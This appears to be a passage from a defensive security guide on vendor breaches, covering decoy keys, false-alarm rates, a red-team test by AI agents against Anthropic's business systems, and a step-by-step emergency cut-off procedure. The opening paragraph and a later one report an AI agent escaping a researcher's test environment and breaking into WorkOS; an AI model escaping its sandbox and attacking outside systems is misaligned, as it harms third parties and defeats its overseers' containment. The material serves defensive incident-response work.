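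WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, had several days to notice an intruder. The company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first access to an internal sales tool to 25 October and the bulk copying to 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the copying had ended. The tool didn't limit how fast a user could send requests. A limit would have slowed the copying, and an alert on the first visit from an unknown address could have prevented it. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment, so this incident wasn't part of that month's hunt for AI keys.

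Investigators often need logs from long before anyone raised the alarm. According to Trend Micro, about two months passed between the first infection at Context.ai and public disclosure of the Vercel attack. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident at Irregular. A company with only 90 days of logs could have studied the first incident but not the second. If 100,000 sessions a month each produce 50 log entries of one kilobyte, a year's logs take up 60 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month to store. Collecting and searching the logs costs more. The logs belong in a separate account where no vendor can delete them.

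### Decoy credentials

A decoy, or canary token, is a fake credential that alerts its owner when somebody tries it. No legitimate job uses it, so any use is suspicious. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, learned of a theft of build-system credentials from a canary alert.

Pellwick could plant a different decoy key with each vendor, for example in the traces it sends to the tracing tool. Each decoy should look like a real key but open nothing. If somebody tries one, Pellwick knows which vendor's data has leaked. The main source of false alarms is Pellwick's own secret scanner, which may find a decoy and test it, so the scanner needs a list of decoys to skip.

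Decoy keys catch only thieves who try to use them. They would not have caught someone who copied driver's licences and left. A decoy file in the same storage might have, because a thief who copies everything would read it and no job ever does.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

Suppose a large AI company's vendors open 100,000 sessions a month and a thief runs one of them. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000, or about 100 a month. Even if it always catches the thief, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

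For N sessions, of which m are misuse, a detector that catches a share d of misuse and wrongly flags a share f of honest sessions gives

share of alarms that are real = dm / (dm + f(N − m))

At half an hour per alarm, the company spends 50 hours a month to find one thief, and an analyst who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% still leaves about ten false alarms for each real one. The rate has to fall to about 0.001% before an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

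Requiring two signals at once reduces false alarms. If each has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and they are independent, both go off together in one honest session in a million. In practice the rate is higher because the signals are not independent. For example, a vendor that moves to a new data centre may change its addresses and its working hours in the same week. The company also misses more thieves when it requires both signals. If each signal catches 80% of them, requiring both catches only 64%, again assuming independence.

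Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends giving an AI model read-only access to the logs and having it investigate every alert before a person sees it. Anthropic sells such models, but using one for 100 routine investigations a month is sensible. The paper suggests starting with one noisy rule and measuring for two weeks how often the model agrees with a human reviewer. Agreement is a weak test when real misuse is this rare, because a model that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. The company should also stage misuse and count how many cases the model flags for human review.

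### Narrow grants make normal behaviour easier to define

Pellwick's inference host may list and read files in one folder, from 16 addresses. The cloud refuses any other request, and the host's software almost never needs to make one, so a refusal is serious enough to wake someone. The integrator's work changes from week to week, so Pellwick can't write an equally simple rule for it.

Suppose 90,000 of the large company's 100,000 monthly sessions use narrow grants with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and the other 10,000 still have a rate of one in 1,000. The total falls from about 100 false alarms a month to about 11. Ten of those come from the broad grants, so the company has the most to gain from narrowing those next. A thief who stays within a narrow grant still won't set off the alarm, but can take only what the grant allows.

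### The Cathedral test

On 26 October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

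Anthropic confirmed that the agents reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It has not said how much of the activity its monitoring missed or how long the agents had had access by then, so they may have already read everything they were looking for.

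The 12 hours may also understate the work involved. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and turned to a business program that Anthropic uses. If so, the suppliers' software was weaker than Anthropic's own. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Washington Post that connecting third-party apps to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone (Europa Press, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic*, 2026).

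The two companies still disagree. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national-security implications and did not disclose all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral, which sells security services, benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a mild one. Neither has publicly named the software or the flaws, so other companies can't check whether they use the same software. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

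### What to ask of an outside test

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but may not encourage them to look at vendors. Under the May 2026 rules of its programme, Anthropic offered $100, at its discretion, for flaws that a third party has to fix. It also told researchers to go no further than necessary to prove a flaw and to keep no data.

A customer can't authorise an attack on a vendor's own servers, so testing them this way needs the vendor's written consent. Pellwick could more easily give a tester one vendor's credential and see how far the tester gets inside Pellwick's own systems. This checks the computed reachable set against what an attacker can actually reach. Anthropic also recommends regularly running an attacking agent against the company from outside, with no credentials. That will find forgotten servers, but it won't show what a thief could do with a stolen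 vendor token.

The tester should keep a timestamped log of every action, and Pellwick should not warn the staff who watch the alerts. Comparing the log with the alerts shows what share of the activity monitoring caught, a figure missing from the Cathedral case. If the tester uses AI agents, Pellwick should ask how the agents' environment blocks access to other companies, since the agent that got into WorkOS was supposed to be in an isolated test.

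### How fast the response has to be

Twelve hours is roughly the time from Friday evening to Saturday morning, so a company that reads its alerts only during office hours would not see an alert from that period until Monday.

Some attacks leave less time to respond. At Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, malware infected an engineer's machine at about 20:27 UTC on 24 November 2025. The company's timeline puts the attacker's first activity at 22:36, about two hours later. Dev Nag, who runs the AI company QueryPal, told PYMNTS that AI agents can break in and start copying data within seconds (*Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*).

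The cloud host Northflank reacted quickly to a breach on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), an alert arrived at 11:43 UTC, engineers looked at it a minute later, and the first network block followed at 12:02. Northflank still told customers to assume the intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. The 19 minutes between the alert and the first block would also be enough time to copy a large model over a fast connection.

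Software should suspend a grant immediately when the signal is very clear and the interruption is tolerable, because no on-call engineer can reliably respond fast enough. Use of a decoy planted with Pellwick's tracing tool would justify automatic suspension, but a login at an odd hour would not. Anthropic recommends leaving containment decisions to people and deciding in advance who may authorise an emergency change and how quickly. A written rule approved by a manager satisfies both recommendations, since a person has made the decision before the incident.

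Pellwick's rules depend mostly on what would stop working:

| Vendor | What stops | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting-notes app, tracing tool | Notes, grading of answers | Software, or the on-call engineer |
| Medical coders, red team | Labelling, testing | The on-call engineer |
| Integrator | New deployments | The on-call engineer, who then calls the head of operations |
| Inference host | The product | Either of two named managers, within 15 minutes |

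### The emergency cut-off, in order

Suppose the tracing vendor calls at 2 am to say that an intruder is in its systems.

1. Preserve the logs. The engineer copies them to the separate account and turns off automatic deletion, because the vendor's cloud or Pellwick's own settings may erase them within days. This should take a few minutes, and if data is leaving at that moment she should start the next step without waiting for the copy to finish.
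2. Revoke keys and end sessions. She disables every credential Pellwick has issued to the vendor, then ends the sessions those credentials started.
3. Block the network paths. She blocks the vendor's addresses from reaching Pellwick and stops Pellwick's own programs from sending it new traces. The second block is easy to forget, and without it Pellwick keeps supplying the intruder with data.
4. Replace every secret the vendor held or could reach. For the tracing tool, these include the model-provider key, the claims-database password that a trace once recorded, and any other credential in the stored traces.
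5. Look for new ways in. The intruder may have created an account, key or app authorisation that has nothing to do with the vendor.
6. Notify. The owners of connected systems come first because they can still prevent losses, followed by the insurers, whose contracts set the notice periods.
7. Restore access, if at all, under a new identity with new credentials.

The blocks come before the new secrets because an intruder who still has access can copy each replacement as it appears. This may have happened to the maintainers of the security scanner Trivy in March.

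Replacing a key often leaves existing sessions running. Many services check the key only once, when a program logs in, and then issue a session token that works without the key until it expires. On AWS, such a session can last up to 12 hours. If a thief used the stolen key to start a 12-hour session at 02:10 and Pellwick deleted the key at 02:30, the thief could continue until 14:10. Pellwick also needs a rule that refuses any session issued before, say, 02:31. It has to delete the key first, or the thief can use it to start another session after the rule takes effect.

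OAuth grants need the same care. They often have two tokens, a short-lived one for making requests and a longer-lived one for getting replacements. Revoking only the short-lived token does little, because the app can immediately request another. Securonix (2026) reports that Context.ai had not yet noticed the stolen OAuth tokens when it blocked its intruder in March, so the tokens still gave access to users' accounts.

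Step 4 fails if staff miss a single secret. Grafana Labs (2026) detected an attack through a compromised software package on 11 May and quickly replaced many of its GitHub tokens, but missed one. The attackers used it to download the company's source code and demanded a ransom on 16 May. A later review found that they had compromised a workflow that staff had initially judged unaffected. If staff have a 99% chance of replacing each of 40 secrets, and the errors are independent, the chance of replacing all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Replacing everything the vendor could reach, without first trying to prove which secrets the attacker took, removes one common source of such errors. Staff can also work from a checklist based on the inventory and test that each old secret no longer works.

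The vendor may revoke some of the access itself. Cypress revoked its customers' sign-in authorisations after its July breach, but customers had to deal with their own secrets. Northflank told its customers to revoke credentials at the services that issued them and to check their AI bills for unexpected use. Somebody at Pellwick should work out from such a notice what the vendor has already revoked and what Pellwick still has to do.

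For step 5, Pellwick can list everything created or changed since the first suspicious date, including roles, keys, scheduled jobs, email-forwarding rules and devices registered for two-factor login. Microsoft (2025) describes a case at a retailer where its response team removed privileges from compromised accounts and revoked tokens. The team then found that the intruders had registered their own two-factor devices and used a remote-access tool called Teleport, neither of which a new password would have removed.

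Before restoring access, Pellwick should ask how the intruder got in and what the vendor has changed. If the vendor doesn't know how it happened, Pellwick can reconnect with less data and narrower permissions, or stop using the vendor. Pellwick should monitor the connection more closely for the first month after restoring it, since the intruder may try the old credentials again.

### What a drill should time

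A drill should measure when access really stopped. Before it starts, someone sets up a copy of a vendor's grant, opens a session with it, and has a script read a harmless file every ten seconds. The team then carries out the cut-off, and the last successful read gives the true time. In Pellwick's first drill, on a copy of the integrator's grant, the times were:

| Event | Time | Minutes since the alert |
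|---|---|---|
| Alert goes off | 22:00 | 0 |
| Engineer opens it | 22:09 | 9 |
| Engineer decides to cut the vendor off | 22:20 | 20 |
| Engineer deletes the credential | 22:24 | 24 |
| Script's last successful read | 23:06 | 66 |
| Staff replace the last secret | 01:45 | 225 |

The engineer deleted the credential but forgot the open session. The session had last renewed its one-hour token at 22:06, so it kept working until 23:06. A drill that timed only the deletion would have recorded 24 minutes. The 225 minutes also matter, because a thief could have used any copied secret until staff replaced it. Automating the replacements would probably save more time than asking the engineer to decide faster.

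At least one drill a year should start at night without warning and assume that the usual expert is unavailable. Anthropic recommends a discussion exercise with five incidents in one week. That would involve almost all of Pellwick's vendors, but the events of October 2026 showed that several suppliers can have break-ins within weeks of each other. Pellwick could start with two simultaneous incidents and use its harm ranking to decide which to handle first.

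### Planned offboarding and reliance on one vendor

In a planned exit, Pellwick moves the work before revoking access. About a month before the contract ends, the owner lists the vendor's grants, exports any data Pellwick needs and starts the replacement. On the last day, Pellwick follows steps 2 to 4 of the emergency procedure, removes the vendor's staff from chat channels and asks for written confirmation that the vendor has deleted its copies. Pellwick should also remove the settings and scripts that send data to the vendor, because a forgotten job may keep trying to send traces after the contract ends.

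Attempts to use the old credentials are a useful warning sign. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an attempt several weeks later means that either somebody forgot to update a program or a thief has a copy.

Leaving a vendor is much harder if the company has no alternative, and managers will be slow to cut the vendor off if they expect the product to stop working. A specialist quoted by PYMNTS advises banks to depend less on any single leading model provider. However, a second provider also needs access, which roughly doubles the chance of a breach at one of them.

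Pellwick can avoid most of that risk with a standby host that holds no data or keys until Pellwick needs it. Pellwick signs the contract, keeps the model ready in its own storage and practises the move twice a year. If an outage costs $20,000 a day and the standby cuts a move from ten days to one, the standby saves $180,000 in an emergency. With a 2% yearly chance of having to cut off the main host, that saving is worth about $3,600 a year. That would pay for two practice runs but not for a second live service at $10,000 a month. Ordinary outages and price rises may justify spending more.

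The standby should not rent its machines from the same cloud provider as the main host, or one break-in could disable both. Pellwick can move easily because it has its own copy of the model. A company that relies on a provider's proprietary model has to switch to a different model, which may need new prompts and will make different mistakes. The company should test the replacement on its own evaluation set before it has to switch.
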